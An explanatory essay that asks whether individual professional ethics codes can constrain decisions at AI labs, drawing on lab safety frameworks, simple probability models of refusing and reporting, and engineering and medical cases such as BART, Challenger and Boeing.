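# Can individual professional ethics codes constrain decisions made by AI labs?

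## What does it mean for one professional's duty to constrain an organisation?

A code of ethics is a professional body's written statement of how its members should act. Engineers, doctors and accountants work under such codes, and many of them also legally need a licence for certain work, which a board can withdraw for misconduct. Under these codes, they should put some things, such as public safety or accurate accounts, ahead of an employer's wishes. People who build AI also have codes, mostly from computing societies, but these are voluntary, and nobody needs a professional licence to train or test an AI model.

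AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, decide whether to release a model to outside users and whether to use it internally, for tasks such as writing code or helping to develop the next model. A lab may use a model internally even if it never releases it. Employees are closest to the evidence for both decisions, and an employee who thinks a decision is wrong may have a duty to do something about it, but fulfilling that duty may not change what the lab decides.

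### Professions, codes and licences

According to GlobalSpec's *Engineering, Business and Professional Ethics*, an introductory text, a profession requires extensive training and specialised knowledge, and it often has an association, a code of practice and a means of licensing. Sociologists have sought a stricter definition but have not agreed on one. According to the encyclopedia article *Profession and Professionalism*, only law and medicine appear on every sociological list of fully developed professions. Sociologists whose definitions do not fit even those two can call the definition an ideal that real professions only approximate.

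The philosopher Michael Davis (1998) argued in *The profession of engineering* that engineers are professionals because they commit to using their specialised knowledge as engineering's code of ethics directs. He treated the knowledge itself, which today usually requires a degree, as a requirement of the occupation. Someone who trains AI models for a living has specialised knowledge, but on Davis's view, whether she belongs to a profession depends on whether she and her colleagues have committed themselves to a code. In earlier work, Davis had added that a profession serves a moral ideal beyond what law, the market, ordinary morality and public opinion already demand. If a code asks only for what the law and customers already insist on, an employer would probably behave the same way without it.

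Professional ethics codes apply to individuals. *Thinking Like an Engineer* (Davis, 2009) argues that a code is central to advising engineers on their conduct and to judging it. *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?* (Davis, 2002) concludes that they do, although Davis regards the two professions as very similar. A chemist and an engineer working on the same product can therefore have different professional duties. Their employer belongs to neither profession and cannot breach either code. The codes affect the company only through what its employees do.

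The consequences of breaching an ethics code depend on whether the work requires a licence. A licensing board can take away a person's legal right to do the work, whereas a professional society can expel a member, who may then continue in the same job.

Most duties in later sections are of three kinds. Suppose a researcher who tests models before release finds that a new one gives real help with making a biological weapon, and that simple tricks defeat its safeguards.

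- A duty to refuse is an obligation not to do or approve work that breaches a standard. The researcher would decline to write the assessment that clears the model.
- A duty to escalate is an obligation to take a concern to higher levels inside the organisation. She would go to her manager, then to the head of safety, and perhaps to the board.
- A duty to report is an obligation to tell an authority outside the organisation, such as a regulator.

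Whistleblower protection forbids punishing someone for reporting but, unlike a professional duty, doesn't require her to report. A researcher who has legal protection but no duty to report can stay silent without violating the law or a professional code. The reverse also happens, when a code obliges a member to report but no law stops her employer from firing her for it.

### Who decides at an AI lab

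At Anthropic and OpenAI, research and evaluation staff produce the evidence and executives make the decisions. Each company has a safety framework, which is a published policy on testing for severe risks and on what the company will do about them.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or deploying the models. They share the decision afterwards with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic needs the explicit approval of the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily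 on marginal risk, the argument that its models look less dangerous given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a standing Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The leadership can also decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

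A board committee on safety and security sits above OpenAI's executives. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief this committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, refers readers to the same procedure for deployment. Under that framework, a model may also be approved for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. These details may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

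Neither procedure lets one engineer or scientist stop the work by withholding consent under a professional code. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, but the officer is a staff member designated by the company under a policy that Anthropic describes as voluntary, and the policy does not require the officer to hold a licence.

### When a duty counts as a constraint

A professional's duty constrains an organisation only if the organisation acts differently from how it would have acted without the duty. This may not happen even if a code exists and an employee follows it. For example, an employee may refuse to do unsafe work that the code forbids, and the employer may then give the work to someone else who does it.

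The change can be a cancellation, a delay, an extra safeguard or a release to fewer users, provided that it would not have happened anyway, which is hard to check. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned settings someone would have to steal to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

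The lab did depart from its earlier plan, but this does not show that anyone's professional duty caused the change. Amodei described the delay as proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also noted that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and that protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Any or none of this may have influenced the leadership. To credit an individual's duty, we would need evidence that training would have started on time without it, and the public accounts contain none.

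It is also possible to underestimate how much a duty constrains an organisation. If managers expect an engineer to refuse, they may never ask her, and the duty's effect is then nearly invisible from outside. Counts of public refusals and disclosures will miss this effect, and they will include cases in which someone objected and nothing happened.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the companies building it are "willing (or required)" to hold it back at signs of trouble. The company and its leaders decide whether they are willing, and a requirement would normally come from law. An individual's duty could matter most when the leaders are unwilling and no law requires them to hold the model back, but the individual also has the least help in that situation.

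### Four links between a duty and a decision

For a professional's duty to change an organisation's decision, she must know of the problem, recognise that she has a duty, act on it despite the personal consequences, and do so in a way the organisation cannot easily ignore.

An employee can refuse work on the ground that a safeguard failed only if they know it failed. Labs limit who sees test results on weapons or hacking because they are sensitive. Anthropic has committed to sharing its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

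To recognise that the duty applies, a professional needs a standard clear enough to show when a particular piece of work breaches it. A structural engineer can compare a calculated load with a permitted one, but AI staff have much less definite standards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Reaching the Critical level did not by itself make the release improper under OpenAI's framework. The test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company had strengthened its protections. An employee who thought the release was wrong would have had to argue that the safeguards were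 insufficient, setting her own judgement against the company's without a standard as definite as a permitted load.

A professional who speaks up may lose her job, unvested shares, a reference and the goodwill of colleagues. Whistleblower protection reduces that risk, while a duty that a licensing board enforces makes silence riskier, since a professional who goes along with improper work may lose her career too. An AI researcher has no licence to lose, so her reasons to act are conscience, reputation and perhaps the wish to keep the respect of people in her field.

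A professional's objection can constrain a lab for several reasons. The law may forbid the work without her approval. Someone with power over the decision, such as a board or a regulator, may listen to her. Or the lab may be unable to replace her in time. If none of these applies, the executives can consider her objection and go ahead anyway.

Because each link depends on the ones before it, their probabilities multiply:

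P(constraint) = P(knows) × P(recognises, if she knows) × P(acts, if she recognises) × P(has force, if she acts)

If every link is 0.8, which is generous, the product is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the last link drops to 0.1, the product falls to about 5%, and raising the other three to 1 would bring it only to 10%. Better ethics training might help people recognise a duty, but it would do little in an organisation where objections have no effect.

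### Refusing and reporting: an illustration

Most labs have more than one person who could do a given job, which has opposite effects on refusing and reporting. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of how AI staff behave.

Suppose a lab needs one person to do a job, any of 20 people could do it, and each would refuse with probability 0.9. Refusal stops the work only if all 20 refuse. If they decide independently, the probability of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For a 50% chance of stopping the work, each person would have to refuse with a probability of almost 97%.

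Reporting needs only one person. Suppose each of the 20 independently has a 5% chance of telling an outside authority. The probability that nobody reports is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one report is about 64%. That probability rises as the group grows.

| People who know and could do the job | All refuse (each with probability 0.9) | At least one reports (each with probability 0.05) |
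|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 59% | 23% |
| 20 | 12% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99% |

In a large organisation, then, a report can be more likely than a stoppage, even if few people are willing to report and many are willing to refuse. But the two columns measure different outcomes, since refusal by all 20 people stops the work, while a single report only informs an authority. If a report has probability *s* of stopping the work, reporting is as likely to stop it as refusal when 0.64 × *s* = 0.12, which makes *s* about 19%. Below that, refusal is more likely to stop the work, even with 20 people in the pool.

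Refusal can also matter without being unanimous, in ways the calculation leaves out. A lab that loses its best evaluator may have to wait or make do with someone slower, and colleagues learn from a refusal that something is wrong.

### When people do not decide independently

Colleagues share information, managers and a culture, and they watch one another, so they tend to make similar decisions. In the extreme case, all 20 make the same decision. The probability that everyone refuses is then 90% and the probability that anyone reports is 5%, the same as for a single person. Agreement among staff therefore makes it more likely that everyone refuses, but less likely that anyone reports, than if each person decided independently.

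Milder dependence between people's choices also makes it more likely that everyone refuses and less likely that anyone reports. If half of all cases are flagrant and each person refuses with probability 0.99, while the other half are murky and each refuses with probability 0.81, the average is still 0.9, but the overall probability that all 20 refuse rises from 12% to about 42%. If each person's probability of reporting is 0.09 in half of the cases and 0.01 in the rest, the average is still 0.05, but the overall probability of at least one report falls from 64% to about 52%. A shared code could plausibly make unanimous refusal more likely by giving people the same standard and some confidence that others will keep to it.

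Dependence between people's decisions can also make refusal less likely. If the lab dismisses the first person to refuse, the other 19 may reconsider. Managers will tend to ask whoever seems most likely to agree. Over the years, people who would refuse may leave or never join.

Reporting has its own weakness in large groups, because each person may assume that somebody else has already spoken. Suppose that each person's probability of reporting falls from 5% in a group of 20 to 1% in a group of 100. The probability that at least one person reports is then about 64% in the smaller group and 63% in the larger one, so the 80 extra witnesses do not make a report more likely.

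### What a required signature changes

A required signature is a qualified person's approval, without which the work may not lawfully proceed. It reduces the number of people who could replace someone who refuses. If only three of the 20 people are qualified to sign, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is about 73%. If the law names one person, the chance is 90%. If two people must both sign, either can stop the work, and the chance that at least one refuses is 99%.

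A legally required signature also means that work cannot go ahead until someone signs. Without that requirement, the work continues unless an objector does something conspicuous to interrupt it.

These figures assume that the employer can't shop around for a signatory. A company enlarges the pool again if it can hire someone more willing to sign, and it lowers the 0.9 if it picks a signatory for being compliant. Lawmakers may also omit the requirement, as in the many US states where an industrial exemption lets company employees do engineering work without a licence.

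In AI labs, some of the substitutes may be AI models. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development is for its models to be able to fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. A lab with such models could continue its research even if every researcher refused to take part, unless law or company policy required a person to carry out some step.

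### Why a report may stop nothing

A report leaves the decision to an authority, which has to read it, believe it, and have the jurisdiction, power and will to intervene. In the illustration, the chance of at least one report was 64%. If the authority investigates half of such reports, and three in ten investigations lead to an order that stops the work in time, the chance of stopping the work this way is 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.3, or just under 10%. That is slightly lower than the 12% for unanimous refusal.

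Time is often the scarcest of these things. If a regulator takes six months to resolve a complaint about a model, its decision may influence the lab's next release, but the model will have been in use for most of that time. Internal use is even harder to constrain, because an outside authority may not know that the model exists until someone tells it. Lotz reported that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. An employee who saw a problem on the first day would have two weeks to find the right authority and persuade it to act.

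## What must engineers do when managers overrule them on safety, and has it worked?

Engineers have long had written rules for disagreements with managers. One well-known American set comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose members hold an engineering licence or are working towards one. NSPE adopted a formal code in 1964, and its own history lists no amendment after July 2019.

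NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires members to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount" and to act as "faithful agents or trustees" for each employer or client. These duties conflict when a manager wants something unsafe, and more detailed clauses set out what the engineer must then do.

### What the code requires

| Clause | When it applies | What the engineer must do |
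|---|---|---|
| II.1.a | Someone overrules her judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property | Notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" |
| II.1.b | She has engineering documents to approve | Approve only those that meet applicable standards |
| II.1.f | She knows of an alleged violation of the code | Report it to professional bodies and, when relevant, public authorities |
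| III.1.b | She believes a project will not succeed | Advise her employer or client |
| III.2.b | Her employer or client insists on plans that breach engineering standards | Refuse to complete, sign or seal them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project |

Clause II.1.a is the main clause for an engineer whose manager overrules her on safety. It gives her a duty to escalate and a duty to report, but the words "as may be appropriate" leave her to decide which outside authority to tell, and arguably whether to tell one at all. The clause does not require her to stop working.

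Clause III.2.b does require an engineer to stop, and it is much more specific than II.1.a about telling the authorities, but it covers only plans and specifications that breach an existing standard. An engineer working on something new that no standard covers must rely on II.1.a and her own judgement of the danger.

The code's confidentiality rule bars engineers from revealing an employer's information without consent, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". An engineer who reports a danger under II.1.a therefore doesn't breach the code by disclosing what the authority needs to know. She could still be breaching her employment contract, which a private society has no power to change.

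NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has interpreted the code through hypothetical cases since 1954, according to NSPE (2026). EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers* describes one case in which an engineer at a defence company documented excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer rejected his reports. The board ruled that he had an ethical right to take the matter outside the company but no obligation to do so, because the case involved public money rather than public safety. In another NSPE case, an engineer rejected a shipment on safety grounds, his supervisor overruled him and later fired him, and he then contacted a federal agency. The supervisor was also a professional engineer, so the code applied to both men.

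NSPE added a clause on strikes to its code in 1965, and until 2001 the code also forbade engineers to take part in strikes, picket lines "or other collective coercive action". A member could refuse alone but risked breaching the code if she organised colleagues to refuse with her. If an employer can replace one engineer who refuses but not twenty, such a rule makes refusal much less effective.

### How a licence and a seal turn clauses into law

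NSPE's clauses have legal force only where state law adopts something like them. Wyoming passed the first engineering licensing law in 1907, and every state now has one. According to *The Future of Professional Engineering* (2018), an NSPE task force report, only a licensed engineer may sign and seal plans and submit them to a public authority for approval. A seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number, and by applying it she takes responsibility for the work. Her state's licensing board can discipline her for failing to put public safety first.

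Several states have written rules very close to the NSPE clauses. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code*, licensed engineers may seal only documents that conform to professional standards and safeguard the public. If someone overrules them and the public is in danger, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Iowa's similar rule (Iowa Legislature, 2025) also requires engineers to tell the employer what the consequences could be. Colorado's version, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces, is weaker because it requires engineers to notify their employer or client "and/or" another authority. An engineer can apparently comply by telling only the employer who overruled her.

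Suppose a developer wants thinner columns than the building code permits. The structural engineer refuses to seal the drawings, and the city will not accept them without a seal. The developer can look for another engineer, but anyone qualified to seal them is subject to the same rule and could lose their licence for breaking it.

### The engineers whom the law leaves out

Most American engineers do not work under this arrangement. NSPE's task force traced the industrial exemption to a 1940s campaign by companies, which argued that the public didn't need their engineers to be licensed because the companies took responsibility for the engineers' work and were liable for negligence. Each state wrote its own version of the exemption, and some are broad enough to cover any engineering done inside an exempt industry. Industry opposition defeated attempts to narrow the exemption in Louisiana in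 1993 and in Texas in 2003.

These sources give no exact count of the people the industrial exemption covers, but three figures come close. According to the task force, only about 15–20% of engineering graduates ever become licensed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2016 annual averages* reports that 22.4% of the 3.1 million people in architecture and engineering jobs had a licence. That group includes architects, who usually need one, so the share among engineers alone may be lower. Stuart Walesh, an engineer who campaigns against exemptions, estimated in *Unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations* (2022) that up to 80% of US engineers work where ethics codes often do not apply or are weakly administered.

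The 80% figure is an upper limit given by an opponent of the exemption, and it includes engineers outside industry, such as those in government. Some unlicensed engineers also work under a licensed one who takes responsibility for their work. Still, all three figures suggest that roughly four in five American engineers have no licence to lose.

Engineering societies disagree about whether engineers in industry should remain exempt from licensing. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) called for an end to exemptions in state law. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), supported the industrial exemption but said it would reconsider if states made it easier for licensed engineers to practise across state lines. NSPE's task force acknowledged that engineers in industry have little personal reason to want a licence, since without one they avoid difficult exams and their employer carries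 the liability.

Walesh argued against licensing exemptions in *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design, 2022). He listed disasters, including the Ford Pinto fires, the Deepwater Horizon explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, at organisations that did not have to put licensed engineers in charge. He conceded that nobody had produced statistical proof that exemptions cause deaths. His list cannot prove it either, because if about 80% of engineers work in exempt organisations, we would expect about 80% of engineering disasters to happen there even if licensing made no difference.

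The gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts in September 2018 are somewhat better evidence, because investigators looked directly at the lack of a licensed engineer's sign-off. A gas company's construction plans left out a critical step, and high-pressure gas entered the pipes serving homes. According to NCEES, the national council of engineering licensing boards, the company's field engineer had no licence, and neither state law nor company policy required a licensed engineer to prepare or review the plans. The construction magazine ENR reported that Massachusetts introduced such a requirement only after the disaster. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, then urged 31 states to end their exemptions for gas utilities.

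Nobody had objected to the Merrimack plans, though, so no manager had overruled anyone. A required seal would have meant one more qualified reader, who might or might not have noticed the omission. According to NSPE, the NTSB found that a stamp would show that a professional with the right skills had approved the plans. That is a good reason to require a stamp, but it doesn't show what happens when a qualified person notices a danger and a manager wants to go ahead.

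AI labs are further from this system than gas companies. Even if a state decided that training a model counted as engineering, lab staff would probably still be exempt as company employees.

### BART: three engineers with no power to stop the trains

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) in California was one of the first railways designed to run its trains automatically. Three of its employees came to doubt the train-control system that the contractor Westinghouse was building. Unger reconstructed what they did in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, using more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles.

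Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, wrote five memos to his superiors, the first by April 1969. In one report, he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average once the system was in full operation. Blankenzee, a programmer, also wrote memos, and received vague replies and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, complained about how BART was supervising installation and testing. None of the three could withhold an approval that the railway legally needed.

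In late 1971, the three engineers went over their managers' heads to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix took up their concerns, circulated a report to the other directors and told the press. According to Friedlander, an engineering journalist who covered the dispute, Hjortsvang thought going public was the worst thing Helix could do for their proposals. In February 1972, a consultant presented the criticisms to the board, which then voted to support management, by ten to two in most accounts. Managers identified the engineers and fired them in early March.

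BART began carrying passengers that September despite the engineers' warnings. Three weeks later, a fault in the automatic control system caused a train to run past the end of the line at Fremont, injuring several passengers.

The objection had more effect outside BART. Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and had telephoned its president the day before the board's public meeting. The society investigated and sent a report to the state senate in June 1972. Legislative investigators acknowledged that report as the starting point for their own inquiry. Their inquiry and a separate panel of engineers both broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns. By 1973, BART was still relying on traditional methods as the final control over its trains. The society's report came before the accident, so the accident alone cannot explain the inquiry. The accident probably does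 explain some of the caution that followed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the objection.

The engineers sued BART for $885,000. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), another professional society, filed a brief that took no position on the facts but urged the court to treat protecting the public as an implied term of every engineer's employment contract, so that firing someone for doing so would breach the contract. Shortly afterwards, BART offered to settle for a reported $75,000. The engineers accepted, partly because they needed the money and partly because they had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. No court ruled on the IEEE's argument.

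Unger clearly sympathised with the three engineers, and BART's managers declined to explain the firings to him, but the sequence of events he describes is fairly clear. The engineers followed the code and took their concerns as far as the board, without changing their employer's decision. They then had some influence through an outside body with the power to investigate, which learned of the problem because a professional society took it up.

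### Citicorp: an engineer who reported his own mistake

A famous success is the Citicorp tower in New York, a 59-storey building that opened in 1977. It stands on four columns under the middle of its sides instead of its corners. In 1978, after a student asked about the design, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, recalculated the effect of diagonal winds and found that some of the steel braces would carry far more force than he had allowed for. He had also learned that the builders had bolted the joints between the braces, although his design called for stronger welds.

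According to Joe Morgenstern's 1995 account in *The New Yorker*, LeMessurier calculated that if a power cut disabled the device that steadied the tower, a storm strong enough to bring it down could be expected about once every 16 years. He told the insurers, the architect and Citicorp's executives. From August to October 1978, welders worked at night to attach steel plates over more than 200 joints. City officials knew about the danger, but the public did not learn of it for 17 years.

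In this case a professional's duty did change what an organisation did, because Citicorp would have had no reason to weld anything that summer if LeMessurier had not disclosed the problem. But the case is a weak test of what happens when managers overrule an engineer, since nobody tried to overrule him. He was an outside consultant and the leading authority on the building. Citicorp owned the tower, used it as its headquarters and would have faced enormous claims if it had fallen, so once the executives believed him, their interests were largely the same as the public's.

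The secrecy is harder to defend, because people who lived and worked nearby had no chance to decide whether to stay away during a storm. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later recalculated the wind loads, and their results suggest that diagonal winds were less dangerous than LeMessurier had feared. A constraint can therefore work even if the judgement behind it is mistaken.

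### Challenger: a refusal and a substitute

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the booster joints would not work properly in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and the forecast was far below that. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and NASA officials challenged their reasoning on a conference call.

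Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had supported the engineers, but he and three other managers then recommended a launch without asking the engineers to vote.

NASA wanted the launch recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

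The engineers came closest to having a veto when the person expected to sign the approval NASA required refused on safety grounds. But NASA's procedure required only that a responsible company official sign, so Thiokol had another official do it, one whose job did not depend on holding a licence that could be revoked.

The executive made the remark about hats to Lund, the head of engineering, who then changed his mind under pressure. Later accounts have simplified this. An NSPE article described the decision as non-engineers overruling engineering judgement, and Walesh wrote that managers made the remark to the lead engineer who had warned them. A rule that an engineer must approve the launch might have changed nothing, because Lund could have given the approval. The rule would have needed to impose consequences on him for changing his mind, or to give the decision to someone the other managers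 could not pressure.

Thiokol's initial recommendation against launching also never reached the NASA officials who gave final approval. Under NSPE's clause on being overruled, the engineers would have had to notify the client, and in a sense they had, because NASA's booster managers were on the call. That duty is of limited use if the people who hear the warning are the ones who want to go ahead.

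After the accident, McDonald and his colleague Roger Boisjoly told the commission what had happened. Thiokol demoted McDonald, then reversed the demotion after members of Congress protested, and he led the redesign of the booster joints. His evidence probably influenced that redesign, though NASA would have had to address the joints anyway after seven deaths.

### Boeing: a required signature from the company's own staff

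Some Boeing employees can legally block certain work by withholding their approval, a power that the engineers at BART and Thiokol lacked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates some of the work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees belong to a unit of more than 1,000 people who inspect aircraft and approve designs under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024). They do this work for the FAA, although Boeing pays them.

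The approvers do not need a state engineering licence. In 2013, South Carolina, where Boeing assembles its 787 airliner, exempted engineers at companies that hold an FAA production certificate. An earlier version of the bill would have covered every manufacturer, but professional engineers successfully lobbied to narrow it, as NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* (2013) describes. The approvers' power therefore comes only from the FAA, as does most of the protection for their independence.

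Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty data had activated a flight-control feature that could push the nose down. A US House committee that investigated the crashes found that some Boeing approvers had known of problems with the aircraft and had not told the FAA. They had the power to refuse or report in these instances but did not use it.

In August 2020, the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million against Boeing. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020) reported that the agency accused managers of pressing approvers to inspect an aircraft before it was ready, harassing them to work faster and threatening to replace them. One manager in the unit had filed a report of undue pressure, and the FAA alleged that Boeing retaliated by declining to interview this "highly qualified manager" for a promotion.

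In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act bars supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with the approvers' work, and it requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects for the role. It also required an expert panel to review how the delegation system was working. The following year, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements still did not make the approvers independent enough, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

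The panel's February 2024 report, which the FAA published, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Some employees, including approvers, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had by then changed who managed the approvers, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). The Seattle Times reported that some employees said they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns. The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled approvers' findings.

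The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). By then, another case of pressure on an approver had already occurred. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned quality control, including events connected with the fuselage panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. But the FAA also found that an approver had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards, and that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed the approver to sign it off anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

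The pressure in that case came nearly three years or more after Congress had outlawed interference, and the FAA proposed the fine at least a year and a half after the pressure. The FAA said it had used its maximum penalty authority. Boeing's 2024 revenue was about $66.5 billion, or $3.1 million roughly every 25 minutes. A delayed delivery can easily cost more than $3.1 million.

Still, an approver at Boeing is in a much better position than McDonald was at Thiokol. A manager who wants the aircraft delivered has to persuade or frighten an approver, and doing so is illegal. The record since 2018 suggests that a required signature is a real obstacle, but how much of one depends heavily on who sets the signatory's pay and prospects. An AI lab would copy the weakest part of Boeing's system if it gave some of its evaluators a formal veto but let the executives in charge of the release decide their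 bonuses.

### What the famous cases leave out

Teachers of engineering ethics return to these cases because they are dramatic, and usually because something went badly wrong. If an engineer says that a part is unsafe and her manager agrees to change it, nobody holds an inquiry. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that engineers raise 1,000 serious safety objections, managers accept 950 of them, and one of the 50 they reject leads to a disaster. Someone who studied only the disaster would conclude that objections fail, even though 95% had succeeded.

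Failed warnings also go unrecorded when no accident follows. Most unsafe decisions do not cause an accident on any particular day, and an engineer whose warning was ignored without consequence has little reason to publicise it. Engineers who expect managers to overrule them may also stop objecting. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the recorded cases.

The philosopher Michael Davis, whose account of professions appeared earlier, and his colleagues interviewed about 60 engineers and managers at ten companies. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, he reported much less conflict than the famous cases would suggest. Managers and engineers usually negotiated until they agreed, and managers were reluctant to overrule engineers on safety, although they felt freer to do so on cost or schedule. The study is small and old, and the interviewees were describing their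 own conduct. Companies that let researchers ask such questions may also be better run than most.

In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of the approvers who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. This was one company at a difficult time, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Perceiving pressure also doesn't mean giving in to it. But 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, so some of it probably went unreported.

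## When have doctors' and psychologists' duties changed what institutions did?

Most American engineers can work without a licence, but practising doctors need one whether they work alone or for a hospital. A doctor who fails in a serious duty can therefore lose her career. This makes medicine a better test than engineering of what individual duties achieve when nearly everyone bound by them can lose a licence for breaking them.

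### What the codes ask of doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest society of doctors in the United States, has a code of ethics that covers refusing and reporting. The AMA describes the code's principles as "not laws, but standards of conduct".

The American Medical Association (AMA) has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980, according to a commentary on the medical website KevinMD (2011). Under the AMA's rule, monitoring a prisoner's vital signs or giving technical advice counts as participation. A doctor may certify the death, but only after someone else has declared it. In 2006, the AMA told doctors not to conduct or directly take part in interrogations.

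Under the AMA's *Reporting incompetent or unethical behaviors by colleagues*, a doctor who knows or strongly suspects that a colleague is endangering patients should report it to the clinical authorities, such as the hospital's peer review body. If the conduct continues, she should go to a higher authority. She should go directly to the state licensing board if the threat is immediate or the conduct violates licensing rules. The doctors who receive her report also have duties, including making sure that someone fixes the problem and telling her when they have acted.

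In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) sets doctors' standards and controls their right to practise. It gives doctors a broader duty to report than the AMA does. Its guidance, *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety*, requires doctors to speak up about dangerous colleagues and about "the systems, policies and procedures" of the organisations they work for. A doctor who thinks her hospital has too few staff to be safe therefore has a duty to say so.

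The GMC uses "must" for duties that a doctor has to meet or justify not meeting, and "should" for those that may not apply or that she may be unable to fulfil. She usually "must" raise a concern inside the organisation. She "should" contact a regulator if the people in charge locally are part of the problem or have not done enough, or if there is an immediate serious risk that an outside body could act on. She "can consider" going public, but only if she has tried everything else and patients are still at risk. She doesn't need proof at any stage, only an honest and reasonable belief.

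The GMC also requires doctors to refuse contracts that would restrict them from raising safety concerns, which protects their duty to report those concerns.

### What a licensing body can do

According to the AMA's *9.4.3 Discipline & medicine* (2022), the heaviest penalty a medical society can impose is expulsion, and most American doctors do not belong to the AMA. Societies should pass credible evidence of crimes connected with medical practice to the state board or another government body. The board can then restrict, suspend or revoke the doctor's licence. In the UK, the GMC investigates and a tribunal can suspend doctors or strike them off the register.

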